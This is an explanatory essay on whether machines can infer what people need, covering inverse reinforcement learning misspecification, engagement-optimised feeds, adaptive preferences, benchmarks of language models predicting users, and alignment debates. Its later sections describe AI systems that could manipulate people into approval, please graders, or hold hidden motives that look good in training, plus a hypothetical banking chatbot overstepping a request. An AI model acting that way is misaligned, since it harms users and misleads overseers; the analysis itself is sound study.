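A practical system has to assume some model of how people make mistakes, and that model will be at least slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, an error in the model can make the inferred reward function badly wrong, however small the error is. This result applies when actions can vary continuously, as with a steering wheel. The worst case is contrived, because for any set of recorded actions, the paper constructs a person who departs from the model only around those exact actions.

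They also prove a more hopeful result. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the average error in the reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model of behaviour, so improving the model lowers the limit on the reward error. The condition roughly requires people to respond steadily to rewards. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must not make them switch to vanilla.

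Hong and colleagues tested the idea on a game in which players land a spacecraft and the learner must infer where the landing pad is. They recorded ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the learner's assumed model came closer to this human play, its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the hidden goal was a single number, and the theory assumes that one reward function fits the data best, which is not true of Ben's nights.

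Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of Oxford have examined the same problem in several papers. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they find that a learner that assumes people choose perfectly can draw the wrong conclusion if that assumption is even slightly off. A learner that assumes noisy rationality still identifies the best course of action as long as the person takes the best option more often than any other. Misjudging how reliably the person chooses (β) does no harm, since it only rescales the rewards. But if Ben values sleep, he takes the worse option four nights out of five, so a learner that assumes noisy rationality can misidentify what is best for him.

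The standard models are also sensitive to mistakes about how much people discount the future. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that any such mistake, however small, can produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. As a hypothetical example, suppose Ben is indifferent about taking an evening course that requires effort this month and benefits him next month, and that he counts next month's rewards at 90% of their value. His indifference fits an effort of 9 units and a benefit of 10, but it also fits 9,000 and 10,000. A learner that assumes 91% might infer an effort of 9,100 and a benefit of 10,000. At Ben's real discount rate, the course would then look like a loss of 100 units, enough to outweigh everything else he cares about.

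Ruling out such huge rewards would block this example, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate reward functions may help, provided the true one is still among them. They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions can be numerically close, as +0.01 and −0.01 are, and still rank every course of action in opposite orders. The two groups' theorems are compatible, since Hong and colleagues' guarantee depends on a condition that Skalse and Abate do not assume. It is unclear how often real human behaviour meets that condition.

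People also seem to discount the future in a way that makes them change their minds. Most methods assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward by the same percentage. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), fits behavioural studies better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of buying a gym membership, worth −1, then exercising, worth −16, and later getting benefits worth 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so it beats going home, which is worth 0. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

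People with the same reward function can behave differently depending on how they deal with this conflict. Someone who sticks to the original plan buys the membership and exercises. Someone who does not foresee the change buys it and goes home. Someone who foresees the change never buys it, and so behaves just like a person with no interest in fitness.

Someone with an unused gym membership might want help doing what they would do if they weighed the future consistently. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner generally cannot work out what that is, even if it has unlimited data on the person's behaviour and knows exactly how they discount future rewards.

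Machines could perhaps learn people's biases from data instead of relying on researchers to specify them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review one attempt to learn biases and rewards in separate steps, which ran into significant practical difficulties. The effort may still be worthwhile, because in the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), using the wrong model of a person's irrationality damaged the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead, so they walked to a poor reward nearby and missed a better one further off. A learner that assumed noisy rationality inferred that the poor reward must be nearly as good.

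The more recent *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a demonstrator's behaviour fits a reward function close to the true one, and proves that what the machine learns then transfers to new settings about as well as the demonstrator's own reward function would. This result is useful when an expert is slightly mistaken about a task. It helps little in Ben's case if he values sleep, because the reward function that fits his behaviour ranks his two options in the wrong order.

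### What people choose and what they say they want

Online platforms face Ben's problem on a large scale, because they see what users do and must guess what is good for them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl even though the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

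In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. Every item in a feed captures the impulsive self with probability p, and the user then moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. This gives

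Average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the thoughtful self wants, and the second covers those the user consumes after that self has had enough. The table shows examples with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Average session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.90 | 0 | 10 items | 10 |
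| More lasting interest | 0.95 | 0 | 20 items | 20 |
| More compulsive | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 items | 6 |
| Most compulsive the user will accept | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 items | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the feed worth 20 to the user from the one worth nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only how compulsive its content is, the longest sessions leave the user with no net benefit. If the content becomes any more compulsive, the user stops visiting, so engagement rises steadily with compulsiveness and then collapses. But if more compulsive content is also more enjoyable, the user's benefit can rise before it falls.

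The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy, so greed does not cause the result. But the thoughtful self's preferences count as the real ones only because the model defines them that way. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable.

Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues looked for a similar gap on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users. They asked each user about ten posts from the top of the feed that Twitter's algorithm had ranked for engagement, and about the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. For each post, the questions included whether the user wanted to see others like it.

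Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, but not for political posts. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. When the researchers ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, angry and hostile posts became less common. However, this risked reinforcing echo chambers, since people may also prefer not to see what their opponents think. The audit covers one platform over a short period, and survey answers may reflect what people wish they wanted. Still, the results suggest that engagement was a reasonable guide to what users wanted in general but a poor one for politics.

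### Are preferences the right target?

Suppose a machine overcame all these difficulties and learned exactly what Ben prefers. If he preferred scrolling over sleeping, even after careful thought, he would still come to harm without sleep, so by the definition of a need he would still need it.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that people who have long gone without something often adapt their desires to what they can get. Sen cites a health survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a terrible famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although Sen considered widows particularly deprived. Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water. They had felt no anger about their situation before a government programme encouraged them to think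 about it. A machine that satisfied only these women's existing preferences would probably not have brought them food or water. A machine can also cause such adaptation, as Alice's assistant did.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences rank people's options but leave out their reasons. Two patients may both prefer the same hospital, one because it is close to home and the other because she trusts its doctors. If the doctors move to another hospital, the two patients will probably prefer different hospitals, and a record of their earlier choices won't show why.

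Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some values may have no common scale. A person may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a richer country without political freedom. She might find neither option better, but also not find them equally good. A reward function has to give each option a number, so it cannot show that she has not settled the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling how people evaluate their options by several standards and then try to weigh those standards against each other. They also propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these norms.

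Defenders of preferences can reply that they never meant to count every passing or ill-informed desire. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. This distinction handles many of the hard cases. Ben might well prefer sleep if he thought clearly about how he feels the next day. The women in Andhra Pradesh did become dissatisfied once they thought about their situation, which supports Harsanyi's view more than it refutes it.

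Information and careful thought may not always undo a lifetime of adaptation. Someone brought up to believe that she deserves less than her brothers might learn every relevant fact about nutrition and still give them the larger share. If a defender of Harsanyi replies that she has not reasoned well enough, the defender is using a standard of good reasoning, in place of a theory of needs, to judge what she needs. Informed preferences are also harder to infer from behaviour, because nobody can observe how a perfectly informed Ben would behave. A machine would have to predict this using assumptions about which of his actual choices are mistakes.

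This creates a risk of paternalism, because a machine could overrule anyone on the grounds that they would want something else if they knew better. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that language models should learn each user's own preferences, partly because people have a right to define their own values. Current training data come mainly from English-speaking, Western and educated people, so a model that judges what is good for everyone may just impose their norms. The negotiated norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose could have the same flaw if some groups have little say in them. But respecting each person's stated preferences does not solve the problem of adaptation, since the most deprived people may ask for the least. Gârbacea also accepts that personalisation can make manipulation easier, and wants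 universal safety limits on it.

Sen and Nussbaum also answer the charge of paternalism. They want societies to secure people's opportunities, which they call capabilities, without forcing anyone to use them. A person with enough food can still choose to fast, but a starving person has no such choice. An assistant following this approach could tell Ben how his late nights seem to be harming him and offer to lock his phone at eleven, but leave the decision to him. He may well accept if it makes the offer at lunchtime and refuse if it waits until he is in bed with his phone. The assistant still has to decide when to ask, and that decision affects which of Ben's preferences it acts on.

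## How well language models read people

Ben tells a friend that he scrolled until 2 a.m. again and hates himself for it. The friend understands that he would rather have slept. An inverse reinforcement learner can't use this remark unless someone has first specified how people's remarks relate to their rewards. A language model can interpret it much as the friend does, because it has learned to predict an enormous amount of writing in which people explain their choices, regret them and complain about help they did not want.

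According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people use shared assumptions to judge each other's goals. Human writing is full of these assumptions, and a model that predicts such writing well has to pick up many of them. The model still needs assumptions to work out what Ben wants, but nobody has to write them down. They may be wrong about Ben, who might only be saying what people usually say about their phones. Experiments are needed to measure how often a model is right about someone.

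### Noticing what someone has not asked for

Offering help at the right time can be harder than knowing what help to offer. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASK*, tested this on 100 transcripts of real speech from work, study and daily life. After each turn, a model could offer something useful, such as a warning or a missing fact, or stay silent. Annotators had marked about 42% of the 3,936 turns as moments when the user needed help, and GPT-5.2 judged whether the model's responses met those needs. "Need" has a looser meaning here than in philosophy, since most people aren't harmed by missing a timely fact.

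The main score is the average of two success rates, one for turns where the model should stay silent and one for turns where it should speak. A model that never spoke would get 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it would score 50%.

| Model | Success when help was needed | Success when silence was best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentFlow | 83.1% | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.3% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
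| GPT-5 Mini | 66.5% | 88.0% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 71.2% | 71.8% | 71.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9% | 93.4% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.3% | 90.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.8% | 88.9% | 58.9% |

Many models were good at helping or at staying silent, but not both. If 42 of 100 turns called for help, Claude Haiku 4.5 would give suitable help on about 16 of them and interrupt needlessly on about 4 of the other 58. Gemini 3 Flash would help on 35 and interrupt on 13. Which is the better assistant depends on how much harm an interruption does, which is probably more in a meeting than at home.

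The models also got worse as conversations went on. Between the first four turns and turns 57 to 60, Gemini 3 Flash's success at staying silent fell from 96% to 73%, while GPT-5 Mini's success at helping fell from 80% to 51%. IntentFlow's average stayed above 80% throughout. Xie and colleagues built IntentFlow by training Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 100,000 examples of this task, so the skill seems quite teachable. But they also wrote the test and compared IntentFlow mostly with small, fast models, so the results do not show how well the strongest models would do.

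Annotators may be wrong about when a user would welcome help. For *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked the users themselves. Fifteen people who kept logs of their days marked 111 of 254 moments as times they would have wanted an AI agent's help, and explained why. Ten models from the GPT-5, Qwen and Gemma families then tried to identify those moments. They were scored on F1, which combines the share of a model's offers that people wanted with the share of the marked moments in which it offered help. Working from text, GPT-5 scored 64% and the best model 70.5%. Offering help every time would have scored 61%. In the moments when people wanted help, no model's explanation matched the person's own reason more than 40% of the time.

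A need can also lie behind a question. Someone who asks where Lin Wei is may really want to know whether she is free to talk. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, wrote 100 such questions about characters in simulated scenes, whose moods and availability a system could look up. A model that answered only the literal question scored 0.22 out of 1 for covering the hidden need, and the same model scored 0.73 when it could look things up. The AURA system scored 0.80. It first has the model infer what the user is really after and estimate how far this is from the literal question, then limits the number of lookups based on that estimate.

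Most of the improvement came with access to information about Lin Wei, and much less came from the extra step of thinking about the user. That step helped decide whether to look anything up, but the estimate poorly predicted how much a lookup would help. Li and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to answer the questions and grade the answers, although the gain also appeared with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-Plus. Human raters who could see the true state of each scene did not clearly prefer AURA to the version without the extra step, and they rated AURA's factual accuracy lower.

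Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether models could identify a person's unstated goals. In their example, a bank customer tells a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. Instead, it immediately takes all the money in his checking account and triggers overdraft fees. The tests were planning puzzles in five settings, such as stacking blocks. The researchers gave each model some of the person's goals and the plan the person expected it to follow, then asked it to list all the person's goals and no others. Qwen3.5-27B did best, but its lists were fully correct in only 12% to 52% of puzzles, depending on the setting. Gemma-4-26B's lists were fully correct in 4% to 31%.

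None of the models asked a question unprompted, but the instructions called for an answer, so they might behave differently in an ordinary conversation. A model that lists the wrong goals may also still have understood the person, since it can represent an intent without acting on it. Sikes and Sreedharan then told the models to question another model, which played the person. Gemma's success at stacking blocks rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's best result fell from 52% to 37%. After asking, both models more often listed goals that the person didn't have, and the simulated person sometimes gave them false information. The study tested mid-sized open models and did not include a leading commercial one.

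### Predicting one person's answers

There is better evidence about how well the strongest models infer people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues tested 54 models on this task, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Forty-two people kept daily logs for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 four-option questions about their preferences. With no information about the person, the models averaged 35% accuracy. With the full log, they averaged 47%, and the best model reached 55%. When the models also had a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of the survey answers, GPT-6 Astra reached 73% and the best Claude model, Fable 5.1, reached 70%.

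An assistant in ordinary use would be closer to the 55% condition, since it would not normally have a summary of the answers. Even that figure may be too high, because about half the events in the logs were synthetic, written by a model to reflect the person's preferences. When Zhang and colleagues removed these events, the accuracy of four representative models fell by 2 to 11 points. However, people do not always answer the same question the same way, so no model could realistically reach 100%.

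Park, Zou and colleagues measured how consistent people are. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised in November 2026), an AI interviewer spoke for about two hours each with 1,052 American adults, who also completed surveys. Claude Opus 5.5 then used the interviews and survey answers to predict each person's answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances.

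| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

With demographic details, the model did almost no better than guessing the most common answer. Adding the interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's consistency in their own answers. The model still scored 67.1% with only a random fifth of the interview transcript.

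The same material did not help the model predict what people did when money was at stake. Participants also played five economic games, and the best-informed simulation predicted their choices with an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's stated values but not how those values turn into behaviour under different incentives. A model given a two-hour interview with Ben may therefore predict what he will say about sleep better than what he will do at night.

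Companies sell simulations of particular people as "digital twins". *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that an earlier set of twins, built from more than 500 answers per person, reached an accuracy of about 0.72, or 88% of people's consistency with their own answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared their answers with those of their twins. Accuracy in this test depends on how close the two answers are, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

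The twins' accuracy averaged 0.748. Twins that had only demographic details scored 0.746, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Nearly all of the twins' accuracy was therefore possible without knowing anything about the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from personality questionnaires, where a low average error often did not mean that a model had captured the individual.

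Peng and colleagues also measured correlation, which shows how well the twins put people in the right order. It was 0.20 for the full twins, 0.15 for twins given only demographic details and 0.08 for twins given no personal information. The researchers explain how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic details might answer 3 for both, while fuller twins might answer 3 and 5. The fuller twins put the two people in the right order, but each answer is still off by one point.

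Park and colleagues repeated one of these checks with a better result. Their best-informed simulation gave the same answer as the person 73% of the time and the same answer as a simulation with no personal information 64% of the time, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the generic model than to the people. The choice of model does not obviously explain the difference, since Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1 but newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve their results much. The questions may matter more. Many of Peng and colleagues' questions were new, while a long interview about someone's life is likely to touch on topics in the General Social Survey. The interviews contained the answers to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more.

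### Predicting choices without explaining them

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained further on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. The average penalty, −ln of the probability given to the actual choice, was 0.44 for Centaur and 0.56 for the specialised models. This is equivalent to giving the actual choices a typical probability of 64% instead of 57%.

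Centaur makes these predictions after seeing the person's previous choices in the experiment. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested how it plays on its own. In one task, a player repeatedly chooses between two options. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds switch after 50 rounds. People notice the switch within several rounds and change their choice, but in some runs Centaur kept choosing the option that now paid out only 20% of the time. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like play in three other tasks, but Namazova and colleagues failed to find the human pattern in one of them.

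A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice can be right in most rounds of this game and still miss the switch. Similarly, predicting that Ben will do tonight what he did last night will often be right, but it will be wrong whenever his habits change, which is when an adviser most needs to notice. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing a mechanism of thought behind it. This matters for understanding needs as well as for psychology, because even a perfect prediction of Ben's nights would not show whether he wishes he could stop scrolling.

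### From a population to one person

Suppose half of a group rate their lives at 3 out of 10 and the other half at 9. A model that predicts 6 for everyone gets the group's average right but is off by three points for each person. That might be good enough for a government planning a service, but not for a person asking the model for advice.

Models often do better with populations than with individuals because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. The mean answer of Peng and colleagues' digital twins was typically about 0.35 standard deviations from the human mean, roughly as accurate as a survey of eight to ten real people. But a model that predicts individuals well can still misrepresent the population. Park and colleagues found that even their best-informed simulation understated how much people's answers varied and tied their attitudes too closely to political ideology.

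*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four language models could predict life satisfaction, using survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models were given details such as income, health and employment, and predicted how each person rated their life on a ten-point scale. They were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression. Regression had the advantage of being fitted to answers from the same survey, and the language models were older and mostly small: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Still, the worst model's average error was about 0.4 points larger than regression's, a difference similar in size to the effect of losing a job or getting married.

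These error rates are tolerable for some advice and not for other advice. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that when a twin places someone in the top half of a group, the person belongs there about 56% of the time, slightly better than a coin toss. An accuracy of 73% is much more useful, but errors accumulate when advice depends on several guesses. An assistant that makes three such guesses, with independent errors, gets all three right only 39% of the time. Such errors hardly matter when an assistant suggests a film, since the user can ignore the suggestion. But if it doesn't mention a treatment because it has inferred that the user would not want it, it may do harm that nobody notices, so it would do better to ask.

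### Feeling understood

People may feel understood by a model even when it knows little about them. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that replies from an AI system made recipients feel more heard than replies from people did. But recipients felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. A label doesn't change how well a reply fits someone's situation, so feeling heard must depend partly on something other than that fit.

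It can also come from statements that fit almost everyone. In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave students the same personality description, which each believed was written specifically for them. On average, they rated its accuracy 4.3 out of 5. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a model could easily produce this effect, since answers based on no personal information were nearly as accurate as those of the full twins.

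Users can judge how well a model understands them only by comparing its view of them with their own. Ben will notice if an assistant gets his job wrong. But if he believes that five hours' sleep is enough for him, an assistant that agrees will seem to understand him better than one that doubts it, even if he is wrong. Warmth is not a reliable sign of understanding either, since the warmer models in Kirk and colleagues' experiment brought people no discernible psychosocial benefit.

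### Needs outside the tests

Most of these tests treat what people say about themselves as the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues did not ask outsiders to judge participants' preferences because, they argued, a stranger cannot know a person's preferences better than that person does. This is reasonable for preferences, but a doctor may well know about a need that a patient cannot name. The malnourished women in Nussbaum's example did not complain at first, so a perfect simulation of them would not have complained either. A model that predicts people's answers less accurately might even be more useful to them, if its errors arise because it detects that they are short of food.

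The tests also cover short periods. The longest logs in *JARVIS-Bench* span 44 days, and Park and colleagues compared people's answers over two weeks. Loneliness, a slowly worsening illness or the effects of Ben's lost sleep may take months to show. By then, his earlier answers may no longer describe what he wants, and a system could have learned his routine very accurately and come to treat the problem as part of it.

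The results also depend on who takes part. Three quarters of the participants in *JARVIS-Bench* were in the United States, and Park and colleagues worked entirely in English. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were less accurate for people with less education and income. Park and colleagues found that when the model had both an interview and survey answers, these gaps narrowed until they were no larger than the inconsistency in people's own answers. Such detailed information is least likely to exist for people who seldom write online or answer surveys.

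The life-satisfaction study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues shows the problem on a larger scale. After adjustment for individual circumstances, countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models mostly predicted averages within half a point of the American level, even though they were given where each person lived. They also underestimated how much income matters in poorer countries, and their errors were generally larger in countries with less internet use. Giving a model research findings from underrepresented places improved its predictions but did not close the gap. Across the whole sample, the largest errors were for people who rated their lives at 4 or below.

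## Whether understanding people makes a machine serve them

Suppose two assistants have the same perfect model of Alice. Both predict that if they keep encouraging her, she will eat well but keep worrying about her health, and that if they soothe her, she will eat badly but be content. One assistant scores these outcomes by her original request, so it encourages her, while the other scores them by her later satisfaction, so it soothes her. Because they make the same predictions, no test of how well they predict Alice could distinguish them.

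Knowing what someone needs is different from being motivated to meet that need. Yudkowsky, writing in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), connects this to Hume's Law, the principle that facts alone do not imply what anyone ought to do. He infers that a very capable machine could in principle have any goal. It is harder to predict what happens in practice when developers train a machine that already understands people fairly well.

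### A machine rewarded for smiles

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines an innate love of humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build this skill into more capable machines as their source of reward. Five years later, Yudkowsky criticised the proposal in a draft book chapter, asking whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

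Hibbard (2006) objected on a mailing list that such a machine would recognise expressions better than people do, so a smiley face would not fool it. In his *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied with a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. The network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because the photographs with tanks were taken in cloudy weather. The photographs fitted both rules, so the network could not learn from them which one the researchers intended. Pictures of smiling people likewise fit both "a happy person" and "anything shaped like a smile". While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so nobody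 sees which rule it has learned. Once it can build molecular smileys, a machine that learned the second rule would make vast numbers of them even if its developers frowned, because the tiny smiles would far outnumber the frowns.

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a face, but he asked whether it would put them in different categories when working out its reward. Hibbard answered that people broadly agree on what counts as a human being, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. He had already proposed a design in which one part of the machine kept learning from people's agreement what happiness is, while another part learned how to produce it. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the machine could build tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

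By 2008, Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognise people's long-term life satisfaction and to value it. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he conceded a different mistake, acknowledging that a machine could earn more reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. After that, he considered the argument about smiley faces moot.

His admission matters more here than the smileys because a machine that modifies people, unlike one that mistakes a picture for a person, produces people who really are satisfied. A perfect detector of satisfaction would confirm this, as it would for Alice once the assistant has soothed her. Making the machine better at recognising satisfaction would therefore not remove the flaw, and making it better at predicting people would help it modify them.

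### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in his essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" that a superintelligence could understand what its makers really wanted and still not do it. In his view, programmers can't solve this by simply telling the machine to do what they really want, because they have to give it a goal while it is still too simple to grasp what they mean by friendliness. It may later understand them perfectly, but it will still be acting on the goal they gave it. MIRI makes a similar point about people in its research agenda. People can learn that natural selection favoured sexual pleasure because it led to reproduction and still see nothing wrong with contraception.

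Bensinger was thinking of a goal that programmers write in code. Language models instead learn what people mean from text before anyone trains them to be helpful. Barnett (2023) argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that the success of these models should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic.

Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But a machine that understands them might lie about them or stay silent. A machine that openly judges which outcomes are good is more useful, because developers could use its judgements as another machine's goal. Barnett argues that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already do this nearly as well as an average person, and that MIRI had expected it to be hard. In 2016 MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy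 task". He also described the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. GPT-4 generally does what people intend, and Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron.

If Barnett is right, developers no longer have to write down everything people value. Alice's developers could stop rewarding satisfaction and instead have a language model judge whether each action gives her the help she asked for. A competent model would probably judge that talking her out of her worries does not. This would improve on Hibbard's proposal, even if nobody had shown that the judging model cares about Alice.

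Yudkowsky replied under the post that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. The difficulty, he said, was getting the right values into its preferences. He compared good predictions to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which help a little but leave the main problem unsolved. Barnett answered that he had made a different claim from the one Yudkowsky was rebutting, about a usable source of human judgement that exists before superintelligence does. He endorsed another commenter's summary of his view, which was that a short piece of code could now tell a machine to call GPT and ask it what is good.

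One critic responded that a machine could just as easily phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody would think this solved alignment. Others pointed out that a stranger would be slow and lack context, whereas developers could build a language model into the machine and have the model follow each step of the machine's reasoning. This answers the comparison to a stranger, but the machine still needs a reason to act on the model's advice.

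Asking for a judgement also differs from searching for a plan that the judge will approve. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge wrongly approves one bad plan in a thousand. Someone who asks about a single bad plan will almost always get the right answer. But a machine that tries a million will find about a thousand that the judge approves. If it then chooses the one that scores best on some other goal, the judge's low error rate offers little protection.

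### Whether training corrects preferences

Bensinger argued that a machine might acquire accurate beliefs more easily than good preferences because reality "bites back" when beliefs are false. A machine that is wrong about chemistry will fail at chemistry and probably at other things too, but one that is indifferent to human welfare can do chemistry just as well as one that cares.

A commenter called 1a3orn replied that training can also correct bad preferences. Developers decide what to reward, and they can devote half of the training examples to good conduct. For example, a model that had learned never to lie would lose reward in a case where honesty would help a murderer find a victim, so it would learn a more refined rule. On this view, a machine acquires whatever preferences its training reinforces, and developers can make that training as sensitive to human morality as they like.

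Bensinger answered with the example of a machine whose developers reward it for making diamonds. The machine might really want to calculate digits of pi, but believe that making diamonds is the best way to do that, perhaps because it has worked out what its programmers want. It would then make as many diamonds as a machine that wants them for their own sake, and get the same reward. Training can correct a preference only if the preference affects what the machine does during training.

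Both points can be true. Varied training rules out many bad motives, including most of those that would make an assistant unpleasant to use, but it can't rule out a motive that produces good behaviour in every training example. The disagreement is over how likely training is to produce such motives. Vojta Kovarik, another participant, thought existing language models did care about people's preferences, and that the real challenge was to make powerful systems keep caring under much stronger pressure to optimise.

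Looking back a year later, Barnett put less weight on what models know. He says people used to fear a machine that would follow a flawed goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as their users intended. This is better evidence than a correct answer to an ethical question because it concerns what models do. But it comes from situations where users can usually see whether they got what they wanted. Alice's case is harder because she ends up approving of what the assistant has done.

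### What a system trained to please might want

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to modern training in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In its online supplement, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI may like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks instead of red barns, and it most likely has a mixture of such preferences. Each preference leads to a red barn during training, but they could lead to very different behaviour in a more intelligent AI with more control over its surroundings.

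Of these motives, a liking for approving looks bears most directly on whether a machine will serve people. An AI with this motive does good work as long as that is the easiest way to win approval. If changing what people approve of becomes easier, the same motive gives it a reason to change people instead, which is the error Hibbard found in his own proposal. Models can in fact learn to please their graders.

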